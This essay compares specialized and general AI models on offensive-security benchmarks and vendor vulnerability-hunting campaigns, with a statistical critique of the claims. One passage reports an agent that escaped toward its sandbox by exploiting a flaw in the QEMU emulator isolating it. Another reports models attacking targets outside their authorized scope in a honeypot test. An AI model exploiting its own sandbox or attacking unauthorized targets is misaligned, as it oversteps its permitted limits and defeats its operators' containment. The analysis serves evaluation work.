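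AESIR uses seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and the ones TrendAI names are all general models rather than security specialists. Its main model, Claude Opus 4.6, is older than both models it outscored. TrendAI says the other leading entries, from companies such as Microsoft and Wiz, also run frontier models in their own harnesses.

AESIR produced about 30% of its proofs without calling a language model. It began each task with fuzzing, a decades-old method that feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs until one causes a crash. The starting inputs came from a store of more than 15,500 that had worked before. AESIR called a model only when fuzzing failed. Claude Opus, the main engine, handled about 31% of the solved tasks, almost the same share as fuzzing.

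Fuzzing suits CyberGym because the benchmark requires only a crash. TrendAI calls the results exploits, but they wouldn't qualify as exploits on ExploitGym. A system that does a third of its work by mutating old inputs would probably lose much of its advantage there.

The stored inputs are a larger problem for the comparison. They cover more than 180 projects, and CyberGym draws its flaws from 188. AESIR also records what worked on each task and reuses it on related ones. That memory would help a customer who scans the same software every month. But it can also contaminate the harness, which makes the score harder to interpret as a measure of ability on unfamiliar code, because a general model that starts every task afresh has no such help.

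TrendAI also reached its score over 60 rounds of development. If solved tasks stayed solved from one round to the next, the 97% is a record of everything the system ever managed. Even a weak agent would do well on that basis. With a 6% chance of solving any given task in each round, it would eventually solve

$$1-0.94^{60}\approx 97.6\%$$

of them. AESIR is surely much better than that, but the arithmetic shows why a score after many rounds can't be compared with one from a single attempt.

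TrendAI reports spending about $6,000 on model calls and gives $6 as the typical cost of an attempt by an AI agent. Around 1,020 tasks needed a model, so a single attempt at each would have cost about $6,000. Either many attempts cost far less than $6, or the total leaves out most of the failed ones.

TrendAI writes that a better model adds a few percentage points and a better system adds 50. To support this, it would have to run the same models with the memory emptied and the fuzzer off, or run AESIR with Sol as its only model. Its results do show that a good harness with a large store of past results can beat newer models in simpler setups, which is useful to know but isn't evidence for or against tuning.

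### AISLE and the missing search

Anthropic had promoted Claude Mythos Preview by citing serious flaws the model had found in widely used software. *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*, from the security vendor AISLE, reports that the company's chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, showed the relevant code to eight small open models. All eight, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters, detected the main example, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that lets an attacker run code remotely. A model with 5.1 billion active parameters also recovered the core of a 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic had presented as its subtlest find.

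However, Fort had already done the search for flawed code, which may be the hardest part. In the Semgrep test described earlier, general models given a whole source file almost never identified the flawed function. Also, a model that labels a given function "vulnerable" might label the repaired version the same way.

AISLE accepts that the tasks differ. It describes security work as a pipeline of separate jobs: scanning a large codebase, recognizing a flaw, checking it, writing a patch and building an exploit. It considers ability "jagged" across these jobs, meaning that a model that is excellent at one can be poor at another, so a good system should use an expensive model only where it helps.

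AISLE's stronger evidence on search comes from nano-analyzer, a deliberately simple program Fort wrote that goes through an entire codebase without an agent planning its steps. When run on the full FreeBSD kernel, it rediscovered the flaw Mythos had found, at up to 600 times lower cost. It also found new flaws that the maintainers confirmed and patched, including one that had been in networking code for 26 years.

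The new flaws are strong evidence that cheap models can search for flaws, since nobody could have directed the scanner to them in advance. The rediscovered flaw is weaker evidence because Fort knew what a success would look like. The results don't include the number of false positives. AISLE says its commercial system removes 95% of them, but that system adds fuzzing and several models, so the figure doesn't apply to nano-analyzer. If a person or a stronger model had to sort the output, the saving would be well below 600-fold.

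Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had built working exploits as well as recognizing flaws. AISLE's test of the eight models didn't cover exploit construction, which AISLE lists as a separate task.

These small models were general ones, such as OpenAI's open gpt-oss models and Qwen3. AISLE's title refers to specialized systems, but the specialization is again in the harness. As evidence for tuned models, AISLE cites other work: 25 fine-tuned adapters that beat GPT-4 on their own narrow tasks, and IBM's CyberPal. CyberPal did best at matching records to weakness types, which AISLE describes as the task that matters most to defenders. Few defenders are likely to agree, since an agent can do this well and still be unable to find a flaw.

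### OpenAI's Linux campaign

The largest published field result involves a specialized model. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on November 4, 2026, describes a pipeline of agents that searched the Linux kernel for flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Scout agents chose promising code, analyst agents looked for flaws in it, and later stages reproduced the flaws, built exploits and wrote patches.

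The fullest account of the numbers is a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (2026). The scouts selected 5,034 pieces of code, about 7% of the kernel. The analysts found 2,308 candidate flaws there, and the pipeline reproduced 1,724 of them. It then produced 1,169 working exploits for 948 distinct flaws. OpenAI had run a similar campaign in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives a comparison of a specialist with an earlier general model:

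| | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Cyber |
| Distinct flaws exploited | 166 | 948 |
| Cost of model calls | about $514,000 | $1.21 million |
| Cost per exploited flaw | about $3,100 | about $1,280 |

Accounts differ on which model did the October work. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's launch announcement, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) name GPT-6 Cyber. The launch announcement is the more reliable source. Kovacs's *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (2026) also describes the model as unreleased, which fits GPT-6 Cyber, launched on November 5, but not the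 older models.

Bot Mutiny relays OpenAI's statement that both models used the same research harness. That removes a common problem with such comparisons, but OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much on GPT-6 Cyber in October as it did on Sol. If results rose in proportion to spending, Sol would have exploited about 390 flaws with the larger budget, and GPT-6 Cyber's lead would shrink from 5.7-fold to 2.4-fold.

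The true figure is probably between the two. The easiest flaws tend to turn up first, so Sol would likely have found less than twice as many flaws with double the budget. Some of the October spending also rose with the number of flaws confirmed, because each flaw that survived the checks needed an exploit and a patch. For both reasons, GPT-6 Cyber would have found more than 2.4 times as many flaws as Sol on an equal budget, provided that the two runs searched comparable code.

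Even if the fivefold lead were measured cleanly, it would combine the effects of security training and a newer model generation, because GPT-6 Cyber differs from Sol in both. The comparison lacks a run with GPT-6 Astra, the parent model of GPT-6 Cyber, which would help separate the two effects. On ExploitGym, the move from Sol to Astra accounts for about two-thirds of the gain from Sol to GPT-6 Cyber. If the same held in the kernel campaign, Astra would have found most of the additional flaws without any security tuning. But the campaign also depends on picking the right code and persisting through several stages, which ExploitGym doesn't test, so the tuning could matter more or less there.

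The general model, Sol, may have produced some of the most impressive work. Slashdot's summary credits the GPT-6 Cyber campaign with at least ten previously unknown exploitation techniques. But according to the Russian report, OpenAI's researchers found these techniques in a sample of 166 exploits, and Sol exploited exactly 166 flaws in July. The match may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to check which model produced the exploits before crediting the specialist.

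OpenNET reports that a person checked every exploit and patch, so few of the 948 are likely to be fabricated. It also describes an agent that noticed its attempts on the kernel kept crashing for another reason, then found and exploited a flaw in QEMU, the emulator isolating its test machine. Because QEMU is outside the kernel, a benchmark with a fixed list of targets would not have counted this discovery.

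### What a discovery count leaves out

Discoveries in real software avoid the problem of contamination, but totals are a very poor way to compare models. AISLE claims more than 275 CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue of flaws. It says 30 of them are critical and that the total puts it ahead of every AI security company, including Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's total of 948 flaws from one run is not comparable, because it counts exploits that worked in OpenAI's own test machines, and months can pass before a working exploit leads to a catalogue entry.

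Neither total shows how much effort went into it. OpenAI at least published what it spent on the kernel. For AISLE's 275, a reader would need to know how much code the company scanned, for how long, and how much its staff contributed. These details matter because a persistent team with a mediocre model can reach a higher total than a team that runs a good model for a weekend.

The choice of target can matter more than the choice of model. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that AI bug hunters are finding flaws in the kernel so fast that maintainers say they are overwhelmed. A company that runs its system on the kernel can collect hundreds of findings, while one that works on a small, well-tested library may find two. OpenAI's scouts also picked the 7% of the kernel that looked most promising, so multiplying 948 by fourteen would not give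 a reliable estimate for the whole kernel.

A count of flaws doesn't show how serious each one is. OpenAI tested its exploits on an ordinary desktop version of Linux with the usual kernel protections on. In the more restricted setup of kernelCTF, a Google competition for kernel exploits, only 21 of the privilege-escalation exploits worked, equal to about 2% of the number of flaws. That share is low, but the result is still remarkable, since OpenNET counts 26 such exploits from all the competition's entrants in 2026.

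Newer models don't necessarily find more severe vulnerabilities than older ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe vulnerabilities that Sol found.

The Firefox results are better evidence on severity because the ratings came from the browser's maker, Mozilla, which had to fix the code and has no reason to flatter OpenAI. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber produced evidence and repeatable tests for 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla classified as high severity. It also showed that 30 known issues were worse than previously reported. But without an Astra run on the same version of Firefox, it is unclear what the tuning added.

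One well-timed discovery can matter more than dozens of others. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw found with GPT-5.5, a general model, two days before the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin. Five of the six registered Firefox entries then withdrew. Several of those teams had probably been relying on the patched flaw. If so, one discovery made with a general model prevented most of the contest's planned Firefox attacks.

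In the main version of Linux, developers had fixed only 61 of the 948 flaws when OpenAI finished the kernel study. They were preparing fixes for 43 more and publicly discussing another 299. These figures include other people's work, so some of the 948 were not OpenAI's discoveries alone. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) also puts the share under public discussion at about a third. OpenAI had written a patch for each of the 948 flaws, but maintainers still have to review the patches.

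### How many flaws everyone missed

A total also can't show how much a model overlooked, because nobody knows how many flaws real software contains. Comparing what several models find in the same code can at least give a hint. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes such a test, which the security company Echo ran in November 2026. Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 searched three widely used open-source projects with the same harness, code version and checks.

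The three general models produced 446 findings. After Echo removed duplicates, false positives and issues that an attacker couldn't reach, 121 distinct candidates remained. Only one of these came from all three models, while 20 came from two models and 100 came from a single model.

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. If most species turn up only once, many others probably didn't turn up at all. With $m$ surveys, $f_1$ species seen in exactly one and $f_2$ seen in exactly two, a standard estimate of the number missed is

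$$\frac{m-1}{m}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}=\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{100^2}{2\times20}\approx 167$$

By this rough estimate, the three models together missed more issues than they found. The estimate will be too high if some of the 100 candidates found by only one model aren't real or if the models systematically look in different places, and too low if some flaws are hard for every model to find. Still, a vendor's long list of findings doesn't show that few flaws remain.

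Echo concludes that "which model is best" is the wrong question, but the study doesn't quite establish that, because an agent's findings can also change from one run to the next. The findings from two Mythos runs might overlap almost as little as those from a Mythos run and a Sol run. Repeating the hunt with each model would show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from chance.

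Mythos had the most validated findings overall, though no model led on all three projects. The hunt cost $303 with Mythos, $30 with Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3. GLM found validated issues that Mythos had missed, but it was the least reliable at judging what an attacker could exploit. It rated one issue in a very popular JavaScript package critical, while Mythos rated it high and Sol dismissed it as documented behaviour. Testing showed that the issue was real but of low severity. Of 55 candidates that the models had rated high or critical, 31 kept a high rating after Echo tried to exploit them.

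The lack of overlap weakens a common sales argument, that a specialized system found flaws the frontier models had missed, because almost any additional model would find some. GLM-5.3, which had no separate security training, found flaws that Mythos had missed, for $22. To show that specialization helps, a specialized model would have to find more validated flaws than the general model it was built from, on the same code and with the same budget. None of these campaigns includes that comparison.

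## How long specialists kept their lead

A specialist's lead over a frontier model may last only until the next frontier model comes out. A company choosing a specialist needs to know how long such leads usually last, because moving a security team to a new model takes time and money. There is little evidence on this, mainly because hardly anyone retests old specialists.

### Nineteen claims

A general model counts as having overtaken a specialist if it has a higher published score on the same test under a comparable protocol. Protocols are comparable if there is no known change to the test, harness or time limit that could plausibly decide the result. The lead runs from the specialist's release to the general model's. Any higher score counts, however small the gap, so the difference in some entries is within noise. A case that fails any part of this rule is counted as unknown.

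The table applies the rule to 17 specialists whose developers reported a result that matched or beat at least one general model's. Each has one row except GPT-5.5-Cyber, which has three, one for each benchmark score OpenAI published for it.

| Specialist | Released | Test | General model it matched or beat | General model with a higher score | Length of lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B | April 2025 | Record matching | GPT-4o-mini | Unknown | Unknown |
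| Pentest-R1 | August 2025 | AutoPenBench | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | None |
| Cyber-Zero 32B | August 2025 | 323 capture-the-flag tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None |
| CTF-Dojo 32B | August 2025 | 323 capture-the-flag tasks | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None |
| xOffense | 2025 | AutoPenBench | Llama 3.1 405B | Unknown | Unknown |
| CyberPal 2.0-20B | October 2025 | Record matching | gpt-oss-120b | Unknown | Unknown |
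| VulnLLM-R | December 2025 | Labelled functions | o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Unknown | Unknown |
| RedSage-8B-Ins | January 2026 | Record matching | GPT-5 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | January 2026 | Record matching | GPT-5 | Unknown | Unknown |
| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | May 2026 | 150 labelled functions | Codex 5.3 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cisco's tuned Qwen3-8B | June 2026 | Exploits graded by a model | GPT-5 | o3 | None |
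| GPT-5.5-Cyber | June 2026 | SEC-bench Pro | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 days at most |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | June 2026 | CyberGym | Claude Mythos 5 | Not GPT-5.6 Sol | Ahead when last compared |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | June 2026 | ExploitGym, first version | GPT-5.5 | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | August 2026 | ExploitGym, second version | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 24 days |
| apex-flash-1 | October 2026 | 60 security tasks | GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Opus 5 | None |
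| GPT-6 Cyber | November 2026 | ExploitGym, second version | GPT-6 Astra | None when released | Ahead when last compared |
| OpenAegis | 2026 | CyberGym, one hour per task | Kimi K2.7 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pen-Strategist | 2026 | Subtasks on practice machines | GPT-5 | Unknown | Unknown |

Only nine of the 19 claims can be scored. In five of them, the specialist never led, because its developers' own results showed a general model doing better. In the other four, the specialist led at release, but a later general model passed it in two of them.

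Two out of four is very little evidence, and all four cases come from OpenAI. The uncertainty is larger still across the whole table. General models could lead in anywhere from 7 of 19 cases (37%) to 17 of 19 (89%), depending on whether they have since passed the specialist in none or all of the ten unknown cases.

The truth is probably nearer the higher figure for the small models from 2025, since general models have improved so much since then. But this may not hold for every test. Matching vulnerability records to weakness types depends on knowing the labellers' habits, and a specialist with eight billion parameters could keep its lead there for a long time. In a later Cisco paper, GPT-5 scored 72.8% on that test, just above Foundation-Sec-8B's original 72.0%, but Cisco had changed its test setup in between, so it is unclear whether the specialist kept its lead.

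The three GPT-5.5-Cyber rows show how much the choice of test matters. OpenAI released the full model on June 22, 2026, and Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* led with its CyberGym score of 85.6%, against 83.8% for Anthropic's general model. With 1,507 tasks, that 1.8-point lead has a standard error of 1.3 points, so it is within noise. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 84.5%, which is also too close to separate from either score. TrendAI's 97% with a team of general models doesn't count because its harness started with a large store of inputs that had worked before.

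On SEC-bench Pro the specialist had scored 69.8%. OpenAI listed Sol at 79.1% when it launched Astra on September 3, and Sol had been in use since July at the latest. This case is less certain than it looks because OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of effort, and a higher effort setting could account for some of the difference. If this case doesn't count as an overtaking, the total drops to one out of three.

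OpenAI replaced its version of ExploitGym before any newer model had a comparable score. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.5-Cyber on the new version, and Astra beat GPT-5.6-Cyber, so Astra has very likely passed GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym too.

### GPT-5.6-Cyber's 24 days

The clearest case began before the specialist model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, went on sale. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that recent internal tests of Astra, then unreleased, showed significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. The company had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out that Astra posed its highest level of cyber risk. Three days later it launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it rated one level lower.

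OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dates Astra's release to September 3. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for the specialist model GPT-5.6-Cyber. With 898 tasks, the 10.3-point gap has a standard error of 2.3 points and a 95% interval from about 6 to 15 points. The gap is far too large to be chance, unlike the specialist's 1.8-point lead over Sol.

The specialist led for 24 days in public, but it may never have led inside OpenAI. A developer training a specialist on one generation is usually training the next generation too, so customers see a longer lead than the developer does.

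The settings weren't quite identical. OpenAI ran Astra and Sol without ExploitGym's six-hour limit and says this made little difference because both models are fast. It isn't clear whether GPT-5.6-Cyber had the limit. The specialist tends to reason longer than Sol, so a limit would have hurt it more, but the limit would have had to prevent about a quarter of its possible successes to explain the whole gap.

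Access mattered more to customers than the time limit. OpenAI ran its benchmarks with production safeguards off, but the public version of Astra released in September refused to write proof-of-concept exploits. That month, a vetted researcher with GPT-5.6-Cyber could therefore still do work that a public Astra user couldn't, even though Astra was the more capable model. OpenAI planned to loosen Astra's restrictions for approved defenders over the following weeks, starting with tasks such as confirming flaws and analysing malware.

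GPT-5.6-Cyber was slow to reach its customers, though. OpenAI was only opening it to every customer in the Red tier in November (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). By then Astra had been ahead of it for two months, and a newer specialist was replacing it.

GPT-6 Cyber retook the lead for the specialists on November 5 with a score of 48.5%. In the 87 days between the two specialists' launches, a specialist led for 24 days and a general model for 63. GPT-6 Cyber also reached OpenAI's top risk level, but Astra, a general model, was the first OpenAI model to do so.

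GPT-5.6-Cyber may have lost a second advantage at the same time, which was staying within its authorized targets. In OpenAI's honeypot version of ExploitGym, its parent model, Sol, attacked something outside the authorized target in 48.2% of cases, GPT-5.6-Cyber in 5.51%, and Astra in 0%. On those figures, staying within authorized targets was GPT-5.6-Cyber's largest improvement over Sol, much larger than its gain in exploitation. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6-Cyber figure at the GPT-6 Cyber launch, two months after the other two, and may have changed the test in between.

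### How fast the general models moved

There are now three sets of ExploitGym results, and only scores within the same set are comparable:

| Run | General models | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Academic, two-hour limit, May 2026 | GPT-5.4 6.0%, GPT-5.5 13.4%, Mythos Preview 17.5% | None tested |
| OpenAI, first version, June 2026 | GPT-5.5 25.95% | GPT-5.5-Cyber 39.5% |
| OpenAI, second version, August to November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%, GPT-6 Astra 42.4% | GPT-5.6-Cyber 32.1%, GPT-6 Cyber 48.5% |

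Much of the apparent rise in the general models' scores comes from the test. The scores increased threefold in four months, from 13.4% for GPT-5.5 to 17.5% for Mythos Preview, 30.3% for Sol and 42.4% for Astra. But GPT-5.5's own score nearly doubled between the first two rows without any change to the model.

The increases within each set are still large. GPT-5.5 exploited 2.2 times as many flaws as GPT-5.4 in the academic run. The biggest increase was in the Linux kernel, where GPT-5.4 exploited one flaw and GPT-5.5 exploited 22. Wang and colleagues regard kernel exploits as an especially strong sign of ability, because many processes share the kernel's memory and the attacker gets little information after a crash. The score rose by 12.1 points from Sol to Astra, with an interval from about 8 to 17.

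Wang and colleagues also published how far the models' successes overlapped, which allows a paired comparison that isn't possible with most papers. Mythos Preview exploited 66 flaws that GPT-5.5 missed, and GPT-5.5 exploited 29 that Mythos Preview missed. The difference of 37 is nearly four standard errors, so Mythos Preview was clearly ahead in that setup, which gave it an extra instruction file. But the 29 flaws that only GPT-5.5 exploited are a reminder that a team can lose some of an older model's successes when it switches to a better one. The same is presumably true of a team that drops an overtaken specialist.

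Anthropic's later models scored close to Sol. OpenAI lists Claude Opus 5 at 22.0%, Claude Fable 5 at 28.4% and Fable 5.1 at 30.4%. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored higher than all of them, but it beat Fable 5.1 by only 1.7 points. In August 2026, a specialist model was therefore statistically tied with the best general models from two companies.

Irregular's FrontierCyber results show an even faster change. On the same snapshot of the benchmark, Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and Astra solved 86. Astra's successful runs were also much cheaper, assuming the same price per token, but neither model broke into a fully hardened target.

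In its earlier evaluation, Irregular found only a slight improvement in the previous step, from GPT-5.5 to Sol, at a similar or slightly higher cost per success. On short vulnerability tasks, Sol averaged 91% and GPT-5.5 92%. A specialist that beat GPT-5.5 by a few points might have stayed ahead of Sol on such tasks and then lost to Astra by a wide margin. How long a specialist leads therefore depends a good deal on when it comes out. Its lead may last months if it is released just after a big jump in general models, but only weeks if it is released just before one.

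Comparing a specialist's score on one snapshot with a general model's score on another could easily make it look as if one had overtaken the other when it hadn't. Sol's score rose from 19 of 197 challenges (9.6%) to 34 of 226 (15.0%) between snapshots.

### Old tests favour the newer model

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 39.0% on a new version with 20 high-severity flaws from June to August 2026 in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine.

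The two tests measure different things, so the missing 61 points are not evidence of memorization. According to Gooding, the original gives the agent the patch, the vulnerable and repaired programs and debugging tools, and combines the capabilities it shows over five attempts at each flaw. The new version requires code execution. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not permit code execution under the test's constraints, so a perfect score may be impossible.

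Some of the drop is probably due to memory, though. OpenAI itself warns that earlier exposure to old flaws may have raised Astra's ExploitBench score. Gooding describes a task in which Astra failed with the assigned flaw and recalled a different, already known one.

Newer models have an advantage on old flaws, which biases any count of how often general models overtook specialists. A general model released eight months after a specialist could overtake it on a test of old flaws without being any better at unfamiliar code. A specialist built on an old base model is at a greater disadvantage, unless its developer added the newer training material during tuning.

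Testing on recent flaws reduces the bias, and the improvement between general models is still large. Sol scored 5.5% on the new ExploitBench with the limit on turns in place, and 11.5% when OpenAI relaxed it. Astra therefore led by at least 27.5 points, compared with 21.5 on the original. The size of the lead is very uncertain, because with 20 flaws the standard error could be as high as 13 points. But the general models' progress evidently doesn't come entirely from recall.

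On a saturated test, a specialist's lead could appear to last indefinitely, because no model can overtake one that scores 100%. Irregular writes that models are saturating many of the established offensive tests, and that the remaining ones often rely on documented flaws.

### Where Mythos Preview got its skill

General models may have caught up because they became more capable overall, or because their developers also trained them on security. In April 2026, Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's security skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and said it had not explicitly trained the model for them.

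This is plausible because writing an exploit for a memory flaw takes the same close reading of code as fixing the flaw, plus the patience to continue after many failures. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview kept finding exploits long after Opus 4.6 had stalled. That persistence is useful in any long coding task, and a developer could teach it without security data.

But Anthropic's statement is about explicit training, and the pretraining data of any large model contains a lot of security material. Bug reports, patches, competition writeups and exploit code are all on the public internet. Programming exercises can also include repairing vulnerable code. A model can therefore learn a lot about security without anyone intending it, though outsiders can't measure how much.

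Other developers may well train more deliberately on security tasks. OpenAI's launch post for Astra credits research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and describes targeted training for professional environments, but it doesn't say whether that training included security tasks. Capture-the-flag tasks and crash tests are so well suited to reinforcement learning that it would be surprising if no frontier developer used them.

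If developers also train general models on security tasks, comparing those models with specialists partly means comparing two amounts of security training. OpenAI could put the same practice tasks into Astra's main training run or add them afterwards to make a Cyber model. Under the definition used here, the first product would be general and the second a specialist, even if the first had been trained on more security tasks. Astra's win over GPT-5.6-Cyber would then support combining security training with a better model, rather than show that such training is wasted.

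OpenAI's account of its ExploitGym scores describes Mythos as Fable with fewer safeguards. That would make it closer to Astra with the filters off than to a specialized model like GPT-6 Cyber. But because Mythos has its own name and is often discussed as a security model, a buyer could mistake it for Anthropic's equivalent of GPT-6 Cyber.

Anthropic and Google have mostly served defenders by giving them access to general models. Riley reports that Google gave vetted defenders first access to Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026, and that Anthropic reorganized its verification programme into three tiers a week later. OpenAI also uses tiers, but it has trained four separate Cyber models in a year as well. Whether general models overtake specialized ones matters much less to Anthropic's and Google's customers, because those companies' new general models already include any security gains.

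### Retraining on each new parent

When a general model overtakes a specialist, as the overtaking table shows, the developer can repeat the tuning on the newer model and regain the lead. GPT-6 Cyber is an example. VulnLLM-R is some evidence that this works elsewhere too, because the same training gave a higher score on a newer parent model.

Whether a specialist survives the next general model depends on two gains from the same starting point. Let $g$ be the number of points that tuning adds to the parent, and $J$ the number that the next general model adds to it. The specialist stays ahead only if

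$$g>J$$

OpenAI's results allow this comparison on three tests:

| Test | Parent | Gain from tuning ($g$) | Gain from the next general model ($J$) | Ahead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 2.7 | Specialist, by 1.1 |
| SEC-bench Pro | GPT-5.5 | 6.7 | 16.0 | General model, by 9.3 |
| ExploitGym | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.8 | 12.1 | General model, by 10.3 |

The specialist kept its lead only on CyberGym, where GPT-5.5 had already solved more than four-fifths of the tasks, leaving little room for improvement. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra by 6.1 points, about half of Astra's gain over Sol. If the next general model improves as much as Astra did, it will pass GPT-6 Cyber too.

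When $g$ is smaller than $J$, a specialist can lead only from its own launch until the launch of the next general model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber 63 days after Astra. If it released a new general model every 90 days (a hypothetical figure) and a tuned version of each one 63 days later, specialists would lead for 27 days in every 90, or 30% of the time.

OpenAI is also unusually well placed to do this. It owns the parent model, can start tuning before releasing it, and has released its four Cyber models only 69, 49 and 87 days apart. Other companies have to wait for a suitable open model, and may not switch to it even then. Cisco's specialized reasoning model of January 2026 still used Llama 3.1-8B, which Meta had released in July 2024. An independent developer also has to close the gap between its open parent model and the best closed model before it can take the lead.

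Developers also can't assume that tuning will help their next model as much as it helped the last. On ExploitGym, tuning fixed about 18% of GPT-5.5's failures, 3% of Sol's and 11% of Astra's. These figures don't show a trend, because OpenAI changed the test after the GPT-5.5 result and refusals may account for part of each gain.

Part of the difficulty is that training material becomes less useful as parent models improve. In reinforcement learning, a new parent learns nothing from a practice task it always solves. Transcripts for imitation lose their value even faster, since a parent that is already better than the teacher gains little from copying it. CTF-Dojo's transcripts came from 2025 general models, and there is no reason to expect them to improve Astra.

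Still, the argument for retraining is right that a security company's supply of realistic tasks and reliable checks outlasts any single model it trains. If the company keeps making harder tasks, it can use them to train each new parent model, or just to decide which general model to buy.

### Finance and medicine

The same sequence has happened in other fields. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained on a large archive of financial documents. Researchers compared the two that year, using BloombergGPT's published scores because Bloomberg hadn't released the model. GPT-4 correctly answered about 76% of one set of questions on financial reports, compared with 43% for BloombergGPT. BloombergGPT remained slightly ahead at picking out names in financial text.

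Medicine is closer to the OpenAI case, because Google retrained its specialist. The lead on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, changed hands three times in eleven months. Google's first Med-PaLM scored 67.2% in December 2022, and GPT-4 scored 81.4% in March 2023. Med-PaLM 2, built on a newer base model, reached 86.5% in May. In November, Microsoft raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% with more elaborate prompting.

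These are quizzes and short text tasks, so they are weak evidence of how well a model can exploit a kernel or move through a network. Still, GPT-6 Cyber followed the same pattern, in which a specialist regains the lead with a newer parent model. In medicine, the second specialist kept the lead for about six months.

### Why nobody retests

Developers have little to gain from showing that a general model has overtaken their specialist. If the specialist is still for sale, a new comparison could hurt sales, and if it isn't, the team has usually moved on. University groups have a similar but weaker disincentive, because a paper showing that a new model outperforms an old one is hard to publish.

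Developers of general models don't supply the missing comparisons either. When OpenAI launched Astra, it compared the model's cybersecurity results with those of Sol and Anthropic's models, but left out GPT-5.6-Cyber, its own specialist model, released less than a month earlier. A company that omits its own specialist is unlikely to test an eight-billion-parameter model from Cisco.

Published comparisons between specialized and general models tend not to be updated. VulnLLM-R's win over o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is still its latest published result against general models. Dahiya and colleagues could have updated it by adding VulnLLM-R to their test, which would have required only 150 more verdicts.

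Retesting could also favour the specialist. xOffense solved 24 of 33 AutoPenBench tasks with a harness designed around the limits of a 32-billion-parameter model, and nobody has published Astra's score in that harness. Astra would probably win, but the size of its lead matters to a company that can't send its data to OpenAI. Running both models five times on each of the 33 tasks would take 330 attempts, fewer than McGrath ran for a single model in the TrustedSec tests.

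Closed specialist models may be impossible to retest later. Anyone can download Foundation-Sec-8B and test it years from now, but once OpenAI retires a Cyber model, outsiders can no longer run it. The only record is then its old scores, on whichever version of the test OpenAI used at the time. This has already partly happened to GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 39.5% on the first version of ExploitGym but has no published score on the second.
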